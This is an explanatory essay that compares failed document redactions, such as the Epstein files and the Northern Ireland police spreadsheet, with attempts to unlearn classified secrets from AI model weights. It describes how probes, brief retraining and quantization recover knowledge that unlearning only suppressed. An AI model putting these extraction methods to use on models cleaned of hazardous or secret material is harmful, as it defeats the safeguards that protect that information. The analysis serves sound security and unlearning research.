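# Redaction failures and sanitized releases as precedents for removing secrets from AI model weights

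## Documents, model weights and what it means to remove a secret

Redaction means removing or covering parts of a document so that an agency can release the rest. It is one kind of sanitization, which is any process meant to make a secret artifact safe to release, whether by editing it, rewriting it or destroying parts of it. The result, called a releasable version, goes to people without clearance for the original. Governments have sanitized paper documents for decades and have often made mistakes.

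The same problem now arises for the weights of language models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network learns in training and that determine its answers. If a company trained a model on classified nuclear or military data, could someone remove the secrets and release the weights, the way an agency blacks out lines in a report before releasing it?

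### The Pentagon's plan of March 2026

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. An unnamed US defense official described the idea on background, and the Pentagon did not comment, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

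By then, models were already answering questions about secret material on classified networks. The magazine gives the analysis of targets in Iran as an example. Reading a document doesn't change a model's weights, so an operator can remove the secret by wiping the input and the logs. Training does change the weights, and surveillance reports and battlefield assessments used in training could, in the magazine's words, "become embedded into the models themselves".

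The training would take place on a copy of the company's model, in a data center accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon wants to try the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite imagery, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier training contracts covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data.

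The accounts agree on ownership and access. The Defense Department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The accounts cover later use in less detail. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* relays the view of Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He does not expect the information to go public, since these versions of the models would serve only military purposes. He worries that if the whole department shares one model, staff could get secrets from it that their clearance does not cover. This is a release problem with a smaller audience, because a version for staff with lower clearance would need to have everything they may not see removed.

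Owning the data also doesn't settle who owns the weights trained on it. None of these accounts covers that, or whether a company could carry anything from the military copy back into its commercial products. In the simplest case, the company can go back to the model it copied, which was never trained on the secrets. Removing the secrets from the copy becomes attractive only when somebody wants the rest of what it learned.

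The number of models on classified networks has grown since. On May 1 the department announced deals with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others to use their systems on these networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). In September a senior official said the move of classified systems away from Anthropic's models was about 90% complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Such a change of vendor would be much more awkward if the outgoing model had learned secrets, because somebody would have to destroy, lock up or clean the retired weights. A small industry already helps agencies use commercial models without exposing information to the wrong people. One founder in it told Fortune (2026) that the market is probably worth $2 billion.

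A search of public sources in October 2026 found no official statement on how the government would classify such weights. The nearest news is DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), which covers a pilot program to have AI manage the department's classification processes. That is a separate matter from how AI itself would be classified.

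### What the rules protect

The existing rules still give a fair idea of the requirements a cleaned model would have to meet, and the nuclear rules are the most explicit. Restricted Data (RD) is the legal category in the US Atomic Energy Act for information on nuclear weapon design, nuclear material production and related matters. Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) is still classified, despite its name. It mostly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, such as yields and storage sites. The Energy and Defense Departments jointly moved this information out of RD because they can protect it much as they protect other military secrets. The surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the Pentagon plan would normally be classified as National Security Information, under a presidential order, rather than as RD or FRD.

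The Energy Department's regulation, eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), distinguishes information from matter. Information is the fact itself, "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". Matter is the medium, which includes paper, files, email and data in any physical form. On a plain reading, a file of weights is matter, though no public ruling seems to confirm this.

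Declassification can happen in two ways. An authority may decide that the information no longer needs protection, in which case everyone can have it. Or the information stays secret, and the authority decides that a particular piece of matter "no longer contains or reveals" it. This second standard applies to a redacted page, and presumably to cleaned weights too. It includes "reveals" because a page that no longer contains a sentence may still reveal it through what is left.

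The regulation evidently takes inference into account. It presumes total inventories of special nuclear material to be unclassified unless they would reveal the size of the weapons stockpile. It treats the yield range of a US nuclear test as open ("20-150 kilotons" is one of its examples) but presumes the specific yields of weapons to be RD.

Anyone who holds matter that may contain RD and wants to publish it must first have it cleared by the Energy Department's Director of Classification or a delegate, under a section of the same regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. In December 2025 Congress required the Secretary of Energy to have the department's national security documents reviewed for RD before release, a duty now in U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025). That wording covers documents, which a person can read. Portion marking also depends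 on readable text. It labels each paragraph, phrase or sentence with its own classification so that an editor can remove the secret portions and leave the rest, but model weights have no paragraphs to label.

Under the regulation, a leak also does not by itself declassify RD, and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private people produced without a government contract. A model that learned nuclear secrets from a leak on the open web might therefore contain RD even if nobody ever gave it a classified file.

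### One fact on a page and in a network

Suppose the town newsletter in Tarnwick says, on page 3, line 12, that the library cat is named Biscuit. An editor who wants to keep the name secret cuts the line. If nothing else in the newsletter relates to the cat, the name has been removed, and a second person can confirm this by reading the newsletter through.

A model acquires the fact in another way. During training it receives text and predicts the next word. After "the name of the library cat in Tarnwick is" it might at first give "Tiger" the highest probability. A program measures the error and adjusts the weights that contributed to it, each by the same rule:

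new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight increases, so the subtraction moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these tiny changes, "Biscuit" becomes the most likely answer, but no single weight stands for Biscuit. The fact lies in how a great many weights act together, and the same weights are also used for other cats, other libraries and English grammar. Some facts may sit in a narrower group of weights than others, but they can't be looked up by page and line as they could in a document.

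Users also have more ways to reach the fact. They can ask for the cat's name, ask who Biscuit is, or request a poem about the Tarnwick library or a Portuguese version of the newsletter. Preventing the model from answering the direct question does not necessarily prevent it from including the fact in a poem.

Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's trained weights so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch, much as the editor changed the newsletter. The result may be only output suppression, where the model no longer produces "Biscuit" but still encodes it internally. Intelligence services can avoid editing a report by using a tearline, a section written to give the report's substance at a lower classification, without sources or methods.

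The evidence is mixed on how firmly a military copy would retain secrets. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a paper on what a model inherits from the one it descends from, reports that models acquire their knowledge mainly in the first, large round of training. According to the paper, fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on narrower material, mostly teaches format, and adding new facts this way makes a model produce more false statements. If the Pentagon's contractors only fine-tune lightly, the copy may not retain many individual secrets very well. But the paper also includes memorized training data among the things a descendant inherits, and outsiders can extract such data even if the descendant has a new label. Training that left no trace would also be of little use to the Pentagon, since the defense official expected it to make the models more accurate at certain tasks, and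 some of what makes the copy useful is likely to make it hard to release.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to an edited document and an edited model. Did the editor remove the content or only cover it? Does the remaining material reveal it? Can anyone compare versions? How good was the check that the content was gone?

The Pentagon's AI contracts are a good example of document redaction. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They concern July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

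A black box on such a page looks the same whether the text beneath it has been deleted from the file or is still there. Similarly, a model may refuse or give a blank answer either because it has lost the knowledge or because the knowledge no longer reaches its output. To tell which has happened, someone has to examine the contents of the file or the model's inner layers.

Residual information is whatever a releasable version still reveals about the removed part. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated February 27, 2026, has a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted in its entirety. Readers can still learn from the heading that the parties put something about oversight in writing. Clues in a releasable version can also mislead. The papers on Google and xAI that the outlet received have no such section, but the government had yet to hand over the equivalent documents, so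 the gap is little evidence that those companies agreed to no oversight.

In the Tarnwick case, a model without the word "Biscuit" might still reveal that the cat shares its name with something people dunk in tea. The comparison with paper is less apt here, because readers must make their own inferences from the clues on a page, while a capable model can both supply clues and infer the secret from facts that are harmless one at a time.

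The Intercept also found that later versions of the contracts list more deliverables than earlier ones, which showed that the project's scope had grown even though the government had redacted what the new items were. Saved copies of a model's weights can be compared in a similar way, for example from before and after a round of training. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the weights of an original model and its fine-tuned successor to search a large public collection of text for the documents that best matched the training. They then trained a model on those documents.

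On a news-sorting task, this raised accuracy from 65% with randomly chosen text to 80%, compared with an expert benchmark of 88%. On a second task, with web documents, it lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the expert model. In both cases, the method closed well over half of the gap to the expert result.

Morris and colleagues found public stand-ins for the training data but did not reconstruct the originals, and an intelligence report may have no close stand-in on the web. Their method also needs both the "before" and "after" weights. But under the Pentagon plan, the "before" weights would be a copy of a company's ordinary model, which the company already has, as does everyone else if the weights are open. Releasing the cleaned "after" weights would supply the second set.

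The clearest failure with the contracts was the quality of the check. Two of the documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to keep its model's refusals to a minimum. The department and OpenAI responded that these were drafts, that the government had provided them by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision. It is unclear whether a reviewer missed them or somebody pulled the wrong file. The Energy Department has counted such misses in nuclear records, so there is some data on how often they happen.

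*Delete and Retain* (2025), a study of programs that sort documents into classes, compares a program edited to remove one class with a baseline retrained from scratch without that class. The edited program matched the retrained one in accuracy on the remaining classes. In a test, an outsider's ability to tell which documents had been in the training data fell close to chance for the deleted class.

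That is about as good as a check can be, but the models tested only sorted documents and were far simpler than one that can hold a conversation. The study leaves transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work, along with any certificate of how much influence remains after the edit. A reviewer can compare a redacted report with the uncut original, but a similar check on a language model would require training a second model from the start, which is the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid.

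## Text left underneath the redaction

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. One instruction might place the words "the library cat is named Biscuit" at a certain spot, and a later one might draw a black rectangle over them. A PDF viewer carries out the instructions in order, so the rectangle covers the words on the screen. But the text instruction is still in the file, and searching and copying use it rather than the displayed image. If the editor in Tarnwick only draws a black box over the cat's name, anyone who copies the line and pastes it elsewhere gets "Biscuit".

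Redactions on scanned pages can fail in a similar way. A scan is an image, but agencies often use optical character recognition (OCR) software to identify the letters in it, then lay the resulting text invisibly over the page so that people can search it. A name on the page is then in the file as both pixels and text, and blackening the pixels doesn't remove the text.

Dedicated redaction tools fix this by deleting the words everywhere they occur in the file and then adding the box. An editor can also turn the whole page into a flat image, with the black box as part of the picture, and run OCR only afterwards, so the software can't read the redacted words. Kaur (2025), in *'Redact' resurfaces with the Epstein files*, dates Adobe's effective redaction tools to 2006. Ink on paper can fail too. In 2023 Sony revealed confidential information about its PlayStation business because somebody had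 redacted it with a black Sharpie.

### Four cases from 2005 to 2025

In 2005 the US military command in Iraq published its report on the death of Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer. American soldiers had shot him at a checkpoint near Baghdad airport while he was bringing a freed hostage home. Black boxes covered the classified passages, including soldiers' names and checkpoint procedures, but readers copied the text underneath. The military took the file down, but the Italian press already had the full text.

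The UK Defence Ministry made the same mistake in 2011 with a report on nuclear submarine reactors, exposing experts' views on how safe the reactors were. The ministry replaced the file after a newspaper alerted it. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, who had chaired Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, did the same with a court filing. The text they had tried to hide showed that prosecutors accused him of lying about polling data he had shared with an associate, Konstantin Kilimnik. The lawyers filed a corrected version, but reporters had already read the first one.

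At Meta's antitrust trial in April 2025, the company's lawyers released slides with redaction boxes that readers could remove. Much of the exposed material belonged to competitors, and lawyers for Apple and Snap objected in court. Meta was redacting secrets it didn't own, as an AI company would be if it removed the Pentagon's secrets from a model trained on Pentagon data.

### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on November 19, 2025, gave the US Justice Department 30 days to publish its records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019. On December 19, the Department of Justice (2025) told Congress that it was producing hundreds of thousands of pages. Within days, people on Reddit and TikTok noticed that they could read some of the blacked-out passages by copying and pasting them. The Washington Examiner's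 *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files* reports that the newspaper also recovered text this way. According to the article, department officials made the error, apparently by drawing black boxes instead of using Adobe's redaction tool.

The department doesn't seem to have drawn those boxes. In *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, Cohen traces the file to the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands, who had sued Epstein's estate. The attorney general's office filed an amended complaint with the faulty redactions in February 2021. The same document became an exhibit in a related case in March 2022, and in December 2025 the Justice Department posted that case's entire docket in its online library. The fault survived three releases in almost five years, and apparently nobody who passed the file on tested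 the boxes.

The hidden paragraphs contained allegations that one of Epstein's lawyers had signed checks totaling more than $400,000 from Epstein's foundation to young models and actresses, most of it to one woman, and had paid another lawyer who was involved in forced marriages. The first lawyer has denied the suit's allegations, and his attorney told CNN that no judge has found any wrongdoing by him.

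The department's own redactions did better, at least at first. The PDF Association, an industry body for the file format, published *A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025), which covers the first seven datasets (4,085 PDFs, 9,659 pages). Wyatt examined a small random sample and found that the black boxes were part of the image, with nothing underneath. The department had also converted photographs to low-resolution bitmaps, which removes details such as the camera's serial number or location, and had stripped out most of the files' metadata. News sites illustrated stories about "recoverable" redactions with a page from these datasets. Wyatt checked that page and found no hidden content, only garbled OCR text and the page number.

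Wyatt confirmed that two older court exhibits had copyable text under their boxes, and he blamed the department's past processes. For the Virgin Islands exhibit, Cohen's account of the court records is more convincing, because the version filed in 2021 already had the fault. Wyatt's favorable assessment of the department is also limited, because he took only a cursory look at the eighth dataset, which came out a few days later, and finished his study before the largest release.

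That release came on January 30, 2026, with more than 3 million pages, about 2,000 videos and 180,000 images. An Associated Press report in The Standard describes redactions that a double click could override, revealing the text underneath. The report doesn't establish who made the redactions, and some may again have come with older documents. Other names and email addresses had only a thin line through them.

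The January files also exposed email attachments in encoded form. Email programs convert attachments into long runs of letters and digits for sending, and a reviewer had left 76 pages of these characters in an email whose readable parts were redacted. NeoSmart's *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments*, a software developer's blog post, pointed out that the pages still held the attached file. A follow-up, NeoSmart's *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated*, reports that the developer rebuilt it on February 6, confirming that such an attachment could be recovered. The file was an invitation to a benefit, and the developer found nothing remarkable in it. Readers of the blog say they have decoded others, including email threads, but those claims rest on their own comments.

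The reviewer in that case probably looked at the secret and didn't recognize it, because it was in a form that people can't read. Anyone checking the inner layers of a model has this problem all the time.

### Names hidden in one copy and left in another

Most of the harm in the January release came from names that nobody had covered at all. The exposed material included nude photographs with visible faces, bank details and a jail worker's Social Security number. Victims' lawyers said the errors had upended the lives of almost 100 people, according to The Standard.

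The files contained many duplicates, and reviewers had redacted the copies differently. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found one Justice Department presentation six times, each with different information blocked out. With enough copies like that, a reader may be able to recover the hidden text just by comparing them. Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reports that some victims' first names appeared in one document and their last names in another.

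DW's *Epstein files* (2026), an investigation by the German broadcaster, found the same fault in sound recordings. In one copy of a call to a tip line, a bleep covered the caller's phone number, but a second copy in the same dataset included the caller's full name and contact details. DW also describes a transcript in which reviewers had removed a survivor's name from every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Her name was still there at the end of July.

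The department told Fowler and Diaz that 500 reviewers had worked on the files. For 3 million pages, that is about 6,000 pages each, even if nobody looked at a page twice. Reviewers have to apply a rule such as "remove this woman's name" on every page and in every copy, because one miss is enough to identify her. The department also kept learning of identifiers it hadn't searched for. In a February 5 letter to judges, it mentioned nicknames, email addresses and family names that victims and their lawyers had reported.

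On February 1 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, said on television that the errors came to "about .001 percent of all the materials". He had put the total at over 3.5 million pieces of paper, so his figure would mean about 35 pages. That can hardly be right, since one woman alone reported 51 entries with her private banking information. The department soon told Fowler and Diaz that 0.1% of released pages had exposed victims' identifying information. That is a hundred times Blanche's figure, or more than 3,000 pages.

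Even the higher figure understates how often reviewers missed names, since most of those pages presumably never contained a victim's name. A more useful rate would divide the names reviewers missed by all the names they should have removed. The department said it had redacted "thousands of victim names." If reviewers also missed thousands, the miss rate could be many times 0.1%, but nobody has published the count needed to check. Unlearning studies have a similar problem, because a model can have an excellent average score over all questions while still answering the few that matter.

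The department blamed "technical or human error" and began to take files down. By February 2 it had withdrawn several thousand documents and other items, and it promised to repost corrected versions within 24 to 36 hours, if possible. Counts of the withdrawals differ widely. CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law* gives more than 47,000 files, or about 65,500 pages, as of late February. DW found more than 500,000 files missing by mid-February by comparing the department's site with an early copy from a public preservation project, using hashes, digital fingerprints that change if a file changes. DW also saw files reappear days later, so the counts may differ partly because they were made on different dates.

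DW could make the comparison only because somebody had saved the original release, so the department's withdrawals didn't remove every copy. Anyone can also download and keep open model weights. Even if the company published a corrected model the next day, the faulty one would still be on people's hard drives.

The consequences have continued through 2026. The department's inspector general opened an audit in April, and lawmakers introduced a second transparency act in July that would let survivors sue. In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the administration for botching the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) relays an account by Katie Phang, a podcast host who is suing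 over the redactions. According to a sworn declaration in her case, reviewers used Everlaw, a document review platform with AI features, though it isn't clear whether they used those features. She says the judge has ordered the department to produce its administrative record by December 1, which may show what instructions the reviewers had.

### The same fault inside a model

When a language model processes text, each layer computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses. The decoder turns the last hidden state into a score for every word the model could produce. Output suppression stops the decoder from revealing the secret but leaves the secret in the hidden states.

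Suppose a tiny model's hidden state has only two numbers, x and y, and y is 1 whenever the model has identified the Tarnwick cat as Biscuit. The decoder computes two scores:

score of "Biscuit" = x + 5y

score of "Tiger" = x

With y at 1, "Biscuit" leads by 5 points. Softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities, gives it about 99%. If unlearning changes the second line to x + 5y as well, the two scores are always equal, so the model gives each name 50%, whatever y is. Its answers no longer contain the secret, but y is still 1, and anyone with the weights can run the model and read y.

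Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a theorem in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*. In the theorem, S is the secret, C the text so far, R the hidden state and Z the next word. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The theorem concerns one direction v in the space of hidden states, which in the toy model is the direction of y. The hidden state's position along v is an average μ_S, which depends on the secret, plus random noise with variance τ².

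The decoder's sensitivity to v is called ε. To find it, take one step along v, see how much each word's score changes, subtract the part of the change that all the words share, and take the largest change left over. In the toy model both scores change by 5, so nothing is left over and ε is 0. The theorem has two parts:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, a measure of how widely it spreads. It equals the variance if μ_S follows a bell curve. The first line sets a minimum for the information in the hidden state, and the second sets a maximum for the information in the output. If μ_S follows a bell curve with variance 1, the noise has variance ⅓ and ε is 0.1, the hidden state holds at least one bit about the secret, enough to answer a yes-or-no question, while the output reveals at most about 0.014 bits. If an editor reduces ε to zero,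 the output reveals nothing, but the minimum for the hidden state stays the same because it doesn't depend on ε.

The theorem has limited bearing on real models because it treats the noise, and everything in the hidden state outside v, as independent of the prompt. A real model computes its hidden state from the prompt and normally adds no noise. The lower bound also requires a secret that varies continuously. For a secret with a few possible values, such as a cat's name, the entropy power is zero, and the first line reduces to the fact that information isn't negative. The toy model shows that the hidden state can also hold a discrete secret that the output doesn't reveal, but experiments are needed to find out whether this happens in a real unlearned model.

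### Reading the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes, small decoders that try to produce the removed answer from the hidden state at one layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the removed material and tested it on the remaining 20%. In most earlier work, probes chose among a few given answers, but these had to write the answer, which is harder and therefore reveals more when it works.

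They used three standard benchmarks, each with its own model:

- TOFU covers invented authors, and the part to be removed has 400 questions and answers about 20 of them. The model was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights.
- MUSE-News has 100 news articles for the model to continue and 100 questions about BBC news. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights.
- WMDP-Bio covers hazardous biology. The model was Zephyr, also with 7 billion weights, and another language model graded the answers.

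One MUSE-News question asks what year a television presenter hosted Elton John's stag party, and the answer is 2005. After unlearning with three different methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes at layer 28, three layers before the last, produced 2005 for all three.

On TOFU, almost every method left more of the targeted information in the hidden states than in the output. On MUSE-News, probes recovered a good deal of article text from models that could no longer reproduce it. The biology results show most clearly the risk of relying on a single test. RMU, a method that scrambles the hidden states directly, had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy of the methods compared, at 31.2% against 41.6% and 42.5% for two others, so by that measure it had removed the most. But it leaked substantially more to the new probes.

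A probe can also score some points by learning what the answers in a set usually look like. The best control would be the same probe on a model that never saw the material, but the paper mainly compares the probe scores with what each unlearned model's own output reveals, and adds the original model only as a further reference. The stag party example is hard to explain as three lucky guesses, but guessing may account for part of the average scores.

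The probes also had to be trained on most of the removed material, whereas a reader can copy text from under a black box without knowing any of it beforehand. An outsider attacking a cleaned military model would need its weights and a collection of similar secrets, or a good substitute. The attack is therefore harder for a stranger than for someone who already knows part of the secret and wants the rest.

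### Recovery after 75 steps of training

In a second test, which needs less of the material, Reisizadeh and colleagues retrained the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the material that unlearning was supposed to remove. On MUSE-News, each step used only four examples. The table gives two scores for the removed material, one for continuing articles word for word and one for answering questions about the news. Higher scores mean that more leaked.

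| Model | Articles, after unlearning | Articles, after 75 steps | Questions, after unlearning | Questions, after 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

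GradDiff raises the model's error on the removed material, and NPO trains the model to disfavor the old answers. SimNPO simplifies NPO, and SAM extends NPO to resist this kind of retraining. SAM didn't help much, since its article score still went from 0.0 to 41.3, almost the same as plain NPO's.

Two of the scores, 73.2 and 78.9, are higher than the original model's 56.3. A model can't recover more than it once had, so the retraining must have taught those two models some of the text from scratch. This probably happened with the other methods too, because the scores cover the same collection that the training examples came from. The jump therefore overstates how much was still hidden in the weights, by an unknown amount.

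Judging by the question scores, much of the material was never hidden. Every edited model still scored at least 38.7 on questions about the removed news, compared with 63.7 for the original. Asking repeatedly exposed even more. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, leakage was between 80.6 and 93.2 for all the edited models, against 96.4 before unlearning. Unlearning also lowered every model's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep, from 55.2 to between 40.3 and 42.6.

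Removed knowledge can also return without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that storing the edited weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, brings much of it back. This is probably because unlearning changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, both values round to 0.5. The same paper proposed SURE as a remedy, but in the newer tests by Reisizadeh and colleagues, SURE's article score rose from 0.0 to 39.5 after the 75 steps.

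### A remedy aimed at the hidden states

The last row of the table is the paper's own proposal, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). It trains probes at four layers to extract the secret while it trains the model to defeat them. The model minimizes

forgetting loss + α × retention loss − β × average probe loss

The forgetting loss pushes the model away from the removed material, and the retention loss penalizes damage to everything else. The probe loss is the error of the best probes found so far, and it has a minus sign because training is meant to increase that error. α and β set how much each part counts.

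PARS did best in the retraining test on MUSE-News. After 75 steps, its article score was 26.8, about 35% below SAM's, and its question score was about 10% lower. Reisizadeh and colleagues report reductions of 61% and 19%, but their table doesn't support those figures. They also claim "perfect" forgetting on TOFU, where PARS scored 13.0, compared with 26.7 for the original model and 15.6 for the best rival method. After retraining on TOFU, PARS only tied with NPO at 20.4.

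PARS is a modest improvement. An article score of 26.8 is still nearly half of the original model's. PARS also adds about two hours of training on each benchmark and needs 15% to 50% more graphics memory. It was not tested on the hazardous biology benchmark, the closest of the three to a classified secret.

### User error with a known fix

Someone could object that the document failures tell us little about models because they were user errors. A person drew a rectangle over the text instead of using a redaction tool that has existed since 2006. On this view, better training and a quick check before release would solve the problem.

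For documents, the objection is mostly right. Once the editor deletes the text and flattens the page, the text is gone, as Wyatt could confirm by looking inside the files. Bland and colleagues showed in 2022 that the spacing of the remaining letters can still give clues to a missing word. It's less clear that a known fix makes the failures rare. The Manafort filing came 13 years after Adobe's redaction tools, and the Virgin Islands complaint came 15 years after them. The Justice Department had a sound process for its own files and still published a file that someone else had redacted badly. No tool would have helped with the names that reviewers never marked.

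The objection's main point does not hold for models, because the people who ran these unlearning methods made no obvious mistake. They used the published tools as intended, but the secret stayed in the hidden states. One known fix, of a kind, is to retrain the model without the secret material or return to a snapshot from before it learned any of it. This works for the same reason that deleting text from a file works, but it also discards the rest of what the model learned, which the Pentagon would want to keep.

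Checking a model is also harder than checking a PDF. A PDF has a finite number of places where text can sit, and a forensic examiner can go through them. If one probe finds nothing in a model, another probe at a different layer or with more training might still find something. RMU passed the earlier probes and failed the newer ones, although the model had not changed.

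## Metadata, hidden cells and extra copies inside a file

A black box shows readers where information was hidden, but a file can also contain information that doesn't appear on the page. Suppose the Tarnwick editor properly deletes the cat's name, Biscuit, from the newsletter. The name could still be in a colleague's comment, in an earlier draft that the word processor kept, in a small preview picture from before the edit, or in the name of the photo file, biscuit_on_shelf.jpg.

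The visible page is only part of a file's contents. The US Department of Commerce's *Resources for removing hidden data* lists previous versions, author information and embedded photos or spreadsheets as examples of what else a file may contain. Metadata is information about the file itself, such as its author, its date and the software that produced it.

In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's security organizations as a Word file. Richard M. Smith, a computer researcher, extracted the file's revision log, which made it easy to identify the authors and their government positions.

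### Two counts of hidden data

For *Information Leakage Caused by Hidden Data in Published Documents* (2004), Byers entered random keywords into a search engine and found more than 100,000 Word files, all of which had hidden information, according to a news report on the mailing list Information Security News. About half had up to 50 hidden words and a third had up to 500, according to TV Technology's *'Leaky Documents'*, which relays BBC coverage of the study. Byers warned that people might delete their Social Security number from a résumé before posting it online, without realizing that the number could still be in the file. His word counts don't show how often the hidden text was sensitive.

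Security agencies have more reason to be careful than people posting résumés. Adhatarao and Lauradoux (2021), in *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files*, downloaded 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 such agencies in 47 countries. They sorted the files into four levels:

| Level | State of the file | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete metadata | 16,199 | 41% |
| 1 | Some metadata missing | 13,956 | 35% |
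| 2 | No metadata on normal inspection, but other traces remain | 6,196 | 16% |
| 3 | No leak found | 3,313 | 8% |

They counted files at levels 2 and 3 as sanitized, and 24% of the files met that standard. Only seven of the 75 agencies sanitized most of their PDFs, and only three of those mostly reached level 3.

Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that 65% of the sanitized files still leaked sensitive information. These level 2 files are of two kinds. Somebody had used ExifTool, a free metadata program, on 1,237 of them (about 13% of all the sanitized files), and a simple text search recovered all their metadata. The other 4,959 came from software that had written no metadata in the first place. The search found traces of the software used to create these files, but the study doesn't give the number of files with such traces. Some of these files may not have been sanitized on purpose, since the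 software may simply have left the metadata out.

Across the whole collection, metadata revealed the author's name in 33% of the files, although an author's name appeared in the text of only 4%. It also revealed the software in 76% and the operating system in 42%. In 1,814 files, Adhatarao and Lauradoux found the full path of the folder that an image or other file had come from. They sorted the files by author and date and found 154 employees at 19 agencies who had used the same software for at least two years without an update. One author at Pakistan's Federal Investigation Agency used Word 2007 from 2014 to 2019. An attacker could use this metadata to look for computers with old security holes.

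Adhatarao and Lauradoux also gave each agency a score, the average level of its files:

score = (n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃) / n

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of files at levels 1 to 3, and n is the total. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which publishes guides on removing hidden data, had 82 PDFs in the sample, with 24 at level 1, 13 at level 2 and none at level 3. Its score is (24 + 26) / 82, or about 0.6 out of 3. A low score is weak evidence of carelessness, because a public brochure with its author's name in the metadata may have had nothing to hide. The scores measure how thoroughly the agencies clean their ordinary publications, and they may take more care with documents that were once secret. Scientists cleaned their files less often than the agencies did, and the same test found only one sanitized file among more than 500,000 PDFs from two research archives.

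### The Northern Ireland police spreadsheet

Spreadsheets are especially prone to this kind of leak because the visible table is often calculated from data elsewhere in the same file. On August 3, 2023, someone filed a freedom of information request for the number of officers and staff at each rank or grade in the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI). On August 8, the police published the counts in a spreadsheet that also contained the surnames, initials, ranks, departments and work locations of all 9,483 officers and staff.

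The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated, and its *Penalty Notice* (2024) describes how the list stayed in the file. An analyst downloaded the workforce data into Excel, added worksheets for the calculations and put the final counts on one of them. The analyst then deleted all the other visible tabs. Excel displays a limited number of tabs at a time and shows three small dots when there are more, and the worksheet with the names was one of the tabs not displayed.

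The head of workforce planning checked that the counts were accurate and answered the request. The employee handling the request tried to copy the table into a letter, couldn't, and attached the whole spreadsheet. Communications staff then approved it. None of them noticed the dots or knew what they meant.

The police told the ICO that everybody had followed the procedure. The checklists covered contact details, legal exemptions and spelling, but not hidden data. All the reviewers looked at the table meant for release, so another reviewer with the same checklist would probably have approved the file too.

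The file was public for about 2 hours and 20 minutes. On August 14 the police said they were confident that dissident republicans, armed groups that reject Northern Ireland's peace settlement, had the list. The list had no home addresses, but readers could infer from details such as a unit marked "secret" that some of the people on it did covert work. By August 30 officers and staff had made 3,954 self-referrals to the group assessing threats against them.

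The ICO set the fine at £5.6 million, then reduced it to £750,000 under its policy for public bodies. The police switched to PDFs with no hidden layers and to CSV files, which are plain text tables with no second worksheet. This removed many of the places where data can be hidden. But the first version of the rule required a PDF even if the requester wanted another format, and the ICO found that this conflicted with the police's duties under freedom of information law.

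### The leak of Afghan applicants

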